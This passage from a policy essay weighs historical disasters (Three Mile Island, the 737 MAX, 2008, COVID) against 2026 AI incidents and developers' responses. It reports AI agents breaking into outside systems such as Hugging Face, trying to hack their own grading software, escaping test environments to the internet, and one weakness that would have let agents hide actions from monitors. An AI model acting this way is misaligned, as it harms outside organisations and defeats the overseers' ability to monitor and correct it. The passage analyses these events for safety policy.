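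The NRC began a much larger change in 2026. A May 2025 executive order required it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in February 2026 it announced a reorganisation to speed up its work, as POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reported. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026) reported that an internal document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% but keeping the inspectors stationed at each plant. According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision. The letter asked whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety.

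Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, justifies fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's checks are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Forty-seven years without another meltdown support the view that reactor operators need less supervision than in 1979. But supervision may be one reason for that record, and an NRC employee told Nilsen that government inspectors still find significant problems that the plants have missed.

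Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one, and a former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. Some may join later, since several are years away from producing electricity. For now, the incentive is stronger among companies that remember the accident or have already benefited from the reforms than among new competitors in a hurry.

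### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In 2011, airlines were ordering large numbers of a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on the existing 737 because that was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. This software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing didn't mention the software in the pilots' manuals. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) blames pressure to catch up with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the MAX's limitations, and cites the case as a precedent for AI.

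In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the sea near Indonesia. The American aviation regulator then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

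The second crash removed any doubt about the cause, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion. In January 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the US regulator. Only $244 million of that was a fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. Congress passed a law that gave the regulator more control over how manufacturers certify their own aircraft.

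Boeing fixed the software, but in January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. In response, the regulator limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. Losing $20 billion evidently gave Boeing a strong reason to prevent the same accident, but a much weaker one to look for different faults elsewhere in the company.

Airbus had no reason to help Boeing, which it overtook as the largest aircraft maker in 2019 while the 737 MAX was grounded. An accident at one company can therefore benefit its rival, whereas every reactor owner expected to be worse off after Three Mile Island.

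### Banks after 2008

American investment banks also lacked close supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme that left the largest of them to assess their own risks. Several borrowed heavily to buy securities backed by home loans and did not allow for a sharp fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The National Commission recounts this in its warning against self-policing without government oversight.

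Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Congress then authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, so taxpayers took on much of the risk that banks had created. Shareholders lost heavily, but many executives kept the bonuses they had earned during the boom.

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed much stricter rules on banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to be tested regularly on whether they could survive a severe recession. International standards more than tripled the capital that banks had to hold against losses, from 2% of their risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer.

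Congress loosened part of the law in 2018, eight years after passing it. It raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and weaker supervision had contributed. Regulators then proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, and cut the planned increase roughly in half the following year after the banks campaigned against it.

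The core of the reforms has survived these retreats, and large banks still hold far more capital than they did in 2007. But the loosening began while most people in banking could still remember the crisis. Every bank gains from being allowed to lend more and sees that gain each quarter, while the benefit of extra capital doesn't show until the next crisis.

### Biologists who paused before any disaster

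In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had been hurt, and the danger was hypothetical.

Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to its risk. The following year, the US government's main funder of medical research made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested the early fears had been exaggerated.

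Asilomar is relevant here because the scientists acted without first needing a disaster. However, the pause demanded little of them. It covered only some experiments and lasted less than a year, and researchers who complied lost little ground because their competitors were waiting too. Most laboratories also depended on public grants, so governments could easily enforce the rules. The first major biotechnology company, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts this with AI, where a commercial gold rush is already under way, and says that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back".

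Critics of strict AI rules can also cite this case, because experts agreed on a danger that then did not appear. The precautions were a small burden, though, and the scientists could relax them once they knew more.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 was far more harmful than any of these events. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the International Monetary Fund put the lost economic output at $13.8 trillion by 2024. Yet governments did not spend heavily on preventing another pandemic, which suggests that the size of a disaster is not enough to make them careful.

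The White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021, to run over seven to ten years, but Congress never funded most of it. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year for preparedness. The economic loss from COVID-19 was about 1,300 times that annual amount. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to help fill the gap, awarded a total of $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. In 2025, the American government cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, although some of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA technology. Most countries adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, but the United States did not take part.

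Governments spent enormous sums on COVID-19 when it was already killing their citizens, and they produced vaccines faster than almost anyone had thought possible. They were much less willing to pay for protection against the next pandemic. No company faced a lasting penalty, because the origin of the virus remained in dispute and no industry stood to lose its customers if another pandemic began.

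### When disasters change policy

The size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to how much people change afterwards. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied American policy after terrorist attacks, aviation security failures, earthquakes and hurricanes. He found that disasters reliably got politicians to discuss a problem, but media attention alone was not enough to produce new laws. A large part of the public also had to feel that the problem concerned them, organised groups had to press for action, and someone had to have workable proposals ready.

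Organised groups help determine whether building codes change after an earthquake. Stricter codes benefit everyone in a city, but builders notice the cost at once and have a clear reason to lobby against them. Unless engineers or residents have organised too, public attention may fade before the city council votes.

Even when policy changes after a disaster, it can change in the wrong way. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 led Congress to create the Department of Homeland Security and move FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into it. According to Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), the emergency response to the attacks had worked reasonably well and gave no good reason for this reorganisation. The change shifted attention from natural disasters to terrorism and weakened the country's preparation for hurricanes before Katrina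 overwhelmed New Orleans in 2005. Birkland concedes that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed a stronger agency too.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, oil companies and the government made oil transport safer and improved their response to tanker spills. But the National Commission found that they did too little to apply what they had learned to deepwater drilling, where the industry's next major disaster happened 21 years later.

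AI arguably meets most of Birkland's conditions already. Incidents get wide coverage, advocacy groups exist, and proposals such as embedded evaluators are ready to use. But governments could still draw a narrow lesson from an AI disaster. If an AI escaped from a test environment, for example, they might require stronger test environments and change nothing else.

### Four conditions for a stronger incentive

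Society survived the disasters in the nuclear, aircraft and banking industries, so customers, courts and regulators could still punish whoever was responsible. People could trace the harm to particular companies. Similar disasters could happen again, so prevention was worth paying for. In nuclear power and banking, the disasters also threatened the whole industry.

| | Survivable | Traceable to a company | Able to recur | Costly to the whole industry | What changed |
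|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict rules and mutual inspection; INPO has lasted 47 years |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, Airbus gained | Boeing fixed the fault; a different failure followed within five years |
| 2008 banking crisis | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but taxpayers shared the cost | Much more capital; Congress loosened some rules after eight years |
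| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No responsible industry | Little new spending on prevention |

Asilomar is not included because no disaster took place. It shows that people can become careful even when these conditions aren't met, at least when caution requires little sacrifice and everyone stops together.

The last condition determines whether competitors help or hinder safety. Suppose an accident would cost one company $10 billion in sales. If half of those sales would go to a rival, the rival gains $5 billion from the accident and has no commercial reason to prevent it. But if the accident would also scare away the rival's customers and cost it $5 billion, removing a 10% chance of the accident is worth $500 million to the rival. It might then lend inspectors, as the nuclear companies do.

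### Does AI meet the conditions?

Safety advocates point out that a catastrophe that killed everyone would fail the first condition, making the others irrelevant. Defenders of the later-correction argument can reply that smaller failures meet all four. The break-in at Hugging Face did no irreversible harm, people traced it to OpenAI's models, something similar could happen again, and it damaged confidence in the whole industry. Homeland Security Newswire links such incidents to the concern behind Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported his call.

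This reply works only if people can learn from smaller failures how to prevent larger ones. They could in nuclear power, because a stuck valve and a misleading instrument could also have contributed to a much worse accident. But smaller AI failures may not show people how to prevent a disaster caused by a system that behaves well only until it is powerful.

An AI failure is easiest to trace when a developer's own system misbehaves under the developer's supervision, and much harder to trace when someone uses AI to attack others. An attacker could divide the work between several accounts and several companies' models, or download a model and run it where nobody keeps records. But a developer that keeps good records can sometimes identify misuse that investigators would otherwise never connect with AI.

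Lessons from AI failures may go out of date sooner than lessons in nuclear power. The average American reactor is about 42 years old, so an improvement to its valves or its operators' training can be useful for decades. AI developers replace their best models within months, although failures can still recur because developers share many training methods and reuse them in new models.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. Like the nuclear companies, AI developers have reason to fear a shared backlash. Most people don't distinguish carefully between one chatbot and another, so a serious accident could bring restrictions on all of them. But in 1979 the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, where each had a monopoly, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and investors. If clients could easily replace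 an unsafe model with a rival's, the rival would profit from an accident, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Whether a shared threat is enough also depends on the government. Reactor owners knew that the NRC could close a plant, which is partly why INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom was effective. The National Commission reports that power companies defeated regulation of coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and that a dam at a Tennessee plant gave way in 2008, releasing more than a billion gallons of the waste. AI developers may well create something like INPO, but it would have much less power over a careless member if no public authority could stop that member from operating.

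### The limits of the historical record

Five cases are too few to establish a law, and these are not a random sample. People looking for lessons from history study industries that survived and reformed. Passenger airships never recovered from the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, so they are rarely cited as an industry that learned from disaster. Accidents that changed nothing also tend to be forgotten. Both omissions make industries seem more likely to become safer after a disaster than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, because companies that prevented disasters left historians little to study.

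The cases are also mostly American, and countries do not always learn from each other's disasters. Thirty-two years after Three Mile Island, Fukushima's owner was still overlooking safety problems when it inspected its own plant. A former NRC chair told Nilsen that years of collusion between the company and the Japanese government had led up to the meltdown.

All of these industries had time to reform. INPO opened nine months after Three Mile Island, but it took nine years to show that it could force out the management of a badly run plant. Reactors changed little in those years. If AI developers took as long to build an effective system of mutual inspection, the inspectors would be examining models many generations newer than those that first caused alarm.

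None of the cases involves people losing control of a technology that could work against them. Reactors and aircraft do not change their behavior during inspections or hide faults to stay in service, so engineers could trust what they learned from tests and wreckage. The closest parallel may be the coronavirus, which spread and evolved beyond anyone's control. Governments have done less to prevent another pandemic than the nuclear industry did to prevent another meltdown.

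## What AI developers did before and after the incidents of 2026

For almost three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers published promises about what they would do if their models became dangerous. What they did in the months after the break-in is evidence of whether a visible failure leads developers to do more or less than they promised.

### What developers had promised

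A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply, or when it will stop, as its models reach set levels of danger. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards at the required level. The company presented this as both a precaution and an incentive to solve the safety problems, because it could not continue until it had solved them. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their own frameworks by the end of 2025.

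At first, no outsider could enforce these policies, and each company could rewrite its own. OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

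The reasoning follows from the decision rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Today's developer in the earlier table, whose hurdle is 2 points, would keep it. But if a rival has already released a similar model without the safeguard, attackers can use that model instead, and the safeguard may cut the risk by only half a point, in which case the developer would drop it. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could weaken its safeguards, but if every developer promised only to be more careful than the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower the standard for all of them.

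Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer hold back unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

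Both companies still held this view in June. Anthropic published a report warning that AI might soon build its own successors, and supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). OpenAI wanted democratic governments to make the rules and thought no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

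Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model reason the same way when each would like to stop but neither will stop first. However, a company that didn't want to stop could make the same argument. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead."

In at least one case, Anthropic was more cautious in practice than in its policy. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, cites this claim. If the claim is accurate, one of the year's longest known delays began before the July incidents, in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

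### The incidents of July

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had probably attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

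Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Models from Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these failures had therefore gone undisclosed, and perhaps unnoticed, for months.

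The incidents of 2026 happened at a stage that developers had watched less closely than public release. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It now wanted an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework.

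OpenAI had recently learned a similar lesson from another model, which was trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the model revealed failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Shah expected this kind of correction, in which developers notice a fault in a fairly weak system and learn from it.

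### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The two companies imposed the following measures on themselves without an order from any regulator. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts succeed. Pretraining is the earlier and more expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

| Dates | Developer | What it held back | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
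| From 20 July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | In stages, as each workload met new controls |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Many training and test runs involving its new model, Astra | As each one met a higher security standard |
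| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier RL training environments | After several weeks for the training environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October |
| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date given at the time |
| From October | Both | Open internet access for their newest models | Continuing |
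| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, with a possible extension |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | When it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI shut down the service that ran much of its training software on the day it found that agents had attacked and compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It later wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also expected monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed amount of computing power that monitored everything this way would get about 17% less work done. Unlike a pause, this slowdown lasts as long as the company keeps monitoring.

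OpenAI also introduced a rule for when staff should pause an activity. They are expected to do so if its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the revised framework of 2025 had made it easier to continue when a rival did.

After the first round of repairs, a model in training was still able to use a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September, and it got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*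 quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors."

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October. The day before that announcement, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, published their own findings from a pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified this.

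OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of websites and simulated online services. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that a company acting on its own would find it worthwhile to disconnect its data centres, since it might have to move research teams into them. OpenAI's less drastic solution suggests that safety can become less burdensome once a developer has a strong enough reason to look for a practical method.

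Anthropic later made its largest concession, delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and alignment is the work of making it behave as its developers intend. No security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

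Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that it had also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for part of the lost time.

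### What other developers did in the same weeks

New models kept arriving while OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work.

| Date in 2026 | Release or announcement | What was on hold at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download | OpenAI's largest RL run |
| 12 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 | OpenAI's largest RL run |
| 21 August | An experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash | OpenAI's largest RL run |
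| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers first | Some research runs awaiting better security |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's frontier RL training |
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first | OpenAI's frontier RL training |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's next pretraining run |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Four Gemini 4 models from Google | Anthropic's next pretraining run, from November |

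These releases show that both companies could hold back research and still have something new to sell. But the pauses may have delayed later products. A model that reaches customers in September has usually finished most of its training earlier, so a pause in training would mean a longer wait for the next generation, which outsiders can't measure yet.

Google's release schedule fits less well with the idea that a public warning makes a whole industry careful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, even though its models had also entered outside systems. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Amodei treated the same development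 as a reason to slow down. Google did restrict early access to Argon, and it may have strengthened its safeguards in private, but its public conduct gave rivals little reason to expect that it would match a delay of their own.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Much less is publicly known about what xAI and the Chinese developers gave up for safety. Xiaomi released a new open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, also in September, so at least some Chinese companies were still advancing.

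The industry responded partly like the nuclear companies after 1979 and partly like Airbus after the 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic tightened its own controls after a larger failure at OpenAI, although it had found breaches of its own. Other rivals kept launching products while OpenAI made repairs.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work could keep up. He had come to this view because of AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which resulted from AI helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might attempt.

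Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. He thought the models of 2026 were far more informative, and that another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

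In terms of the decision rule, Amodei thought *Δp*, the risk removed by waiting, was close to zero in 2023 and had since become large. His view is a serious version of the later-correction argument. If safety researchers learn much more from advanced models than from primitive ones, a developer can rationally race early and slow down later.

The argument works less well for governments. Lawmakers could have used extra time in 2023 to draft laws, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries, and none of this required a model capable of deception. Amodei himself wrote in September that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Waiting until the danger was visible may have improved the technical research, but it gave the institutions that would have to enforce a slowdown less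 time to prepare.

His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give embedded outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Banks already work with government supervisors this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

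### What rivals promised, and what has followed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach would leave the most dangerous models inside the companies, where the July incidents began. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

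The companies have carried out part of the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by late November. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, and that protecting trade secrets made the promise harder to keep than the companies had expected. Even so, the evaluators can observe a company's training while it is in progress, which the earlier frameworks did not provide for. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a cheating developer would build its lead during training.

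The second step has produced proposals but no binding limit. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted developers to agree on these limits together.

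The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Publishing the figures could help rivals trust one another if they reach an agreement. Without an agreement, rivals might only learn how far behind they are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge made the race more dangerous.

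In his second essay, Amodei asked the American government to require measures that Anthropic was only beginning to adopt voluntarily. His five principles for legislation covered risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the power to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day trial period for its own models, during which it would still use a new model for safety and security research.

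If a developer finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between two-thirds and nearly all of it. The voluntary rule is therefore much weaker than the law its author wants. We would expect this from the models of races, because a company that adopted the longer wait alone would lose ground to its rivals, while a law would make its American rivals wait too.

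### Did visible danger change the incentives?

The case that the incidents led developers to put more effort into safety rests largely on OpenAI. It shut down systems as soon as it identified the attack, paid for more monitoring, and stopped more of its work after the second escape than after the first. This resembles the balance between failures and safety spending described earlier, in which each failure leads to more effort. In a September post, OpenAI also promised to slow or stop any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, and cited its summer pause as an example.

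But the agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. A company whose research computers are under attack loses money and secrets, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to respond even if it cared nothing about outsiders. Its response shows that developers will stop for a fault that threatens them directly, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop for a danger that mostly threatens other people.

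Comparing developers' conduct before and after July can't isolate the effect of the incident, because other things changed too. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI cited both this finding and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so the framework, which predates the incident, may partly explain the slowdown. Amodei gave faster progress as his first reason and the incident as his second.

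Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a change in attitude. In June, the company had emphasised how little a developer could achieve by pausing alone. By November, it was delaying a major training run, although no rival had promised to do the same and no incident had forced it to. It still held part of its earlier position. Amodei continued to call a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the February policy allowed for restraint by a company with a large lead. But he estimated that American frontier developers were rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of any lead Anthropic had.

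### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI's two well-publicised interruptions of RL training lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost," and Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial." Neither company published a figure for lost revenue or progress that would let outsiders check these claims.

The delays look short compared with the periods Amodei described. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the 6 to 12 months in which he thought a group of agents might become able to take over the entire internet, and about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he hoped to gain for safety research. Anthropic alone could not have provided that much time, but voluntary restraint was still far below the amount that Amodei, its main advocate, thought valuable.

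The delays did not clearly lengthen after July either. According to Amodei, Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months before the incidents, and afterward delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. A company can keep using and improving a model it hasn't released, whereas delaying pretraining postpones the model itself, so a delay in training may slow the race more even if it is shorter.

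The length of a pause is also a poor measure of how much it improved safety. In eleven days, OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws and its engineers repaired them. Finding out whether a model would behave differently once it had more power could take far longer, and researchers may not know when they have finished. The developers chose pauses that suited security repairs, and only Anthropic's open-ended delay might also give slower alignment research more time.

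Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained how he would find this out. The pretraining delay has the same problem on a smaller scale. The company has promised to extend the delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January, but it will decide for itself whether they are.

### Reputation and the stock market

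Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus when Amodei published his September essay. The second essay came out 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Given this timing, people may suspect that the caution was a form of advertising.

Tech Trenches makes this case in detail. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. After the listing, Amodei publicly presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run or could confirm when the work would begin.

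The prospectus also gives some reason to believe that the delay was real, as the same post concedes, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to the business, which makes it less likely that the mention was meant as advertising. The essay came too late to influence the original share sale. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it was published, but funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, so the price does not show what investors thought of the delay.

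Others suspect a different commercial motive. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's proposed rules would favour large developers that can afford large legal teams. That may be true of some of the rules, but it would not by itself explain the delay, because a company can lobby for regulation without postponing its next product.

The incentive would still have some value if it came from a concern for reputation. Amodei says that new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that those companies then become interested in the practice. A good reputation can therefore make safety profitable and spread it to competitors. thezvi points out that recruits may praise a practice to fit in, which could mislead rivals about its importance.

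The larger weakness is that a developer's reputation depends on what outsiders can see. Suppose two developers each announce a six-week delay, and one spends the time testing its model while the other waits for new chips. Customers and investors would give both the same credit. Embedded evaluators could tell them apart, but only if they had access to the original schedule, the training systems and the staff who decided when to resume.

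## What customers, investors, insurers, courts and staff have made developers pay

A developer's reputation affects its profits only if customers, investors, insurers, courts or staff act on it. The incentive for safety would strengthen over time only if the costs these groups impose for unsafe conduct also grew faster than the developer's income.

### Customers

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the second week of July 2026, so sales from July to September are the first test of whether customers minded. OpenAI's revenue rose about 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI is a private company, so these figures come from press reports.

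Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people who gave a much higher figure. They put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September and said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. This is hard to reconcile with the quarterly figure. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would earn about $5.8 billion a month. If it earned that in September, the quarterly figure leaves only about $2.1 billion for each of July and August, slightly less than in an average month that spring. Recurring revenue may include contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for, so the quarterly figure is safer to use.

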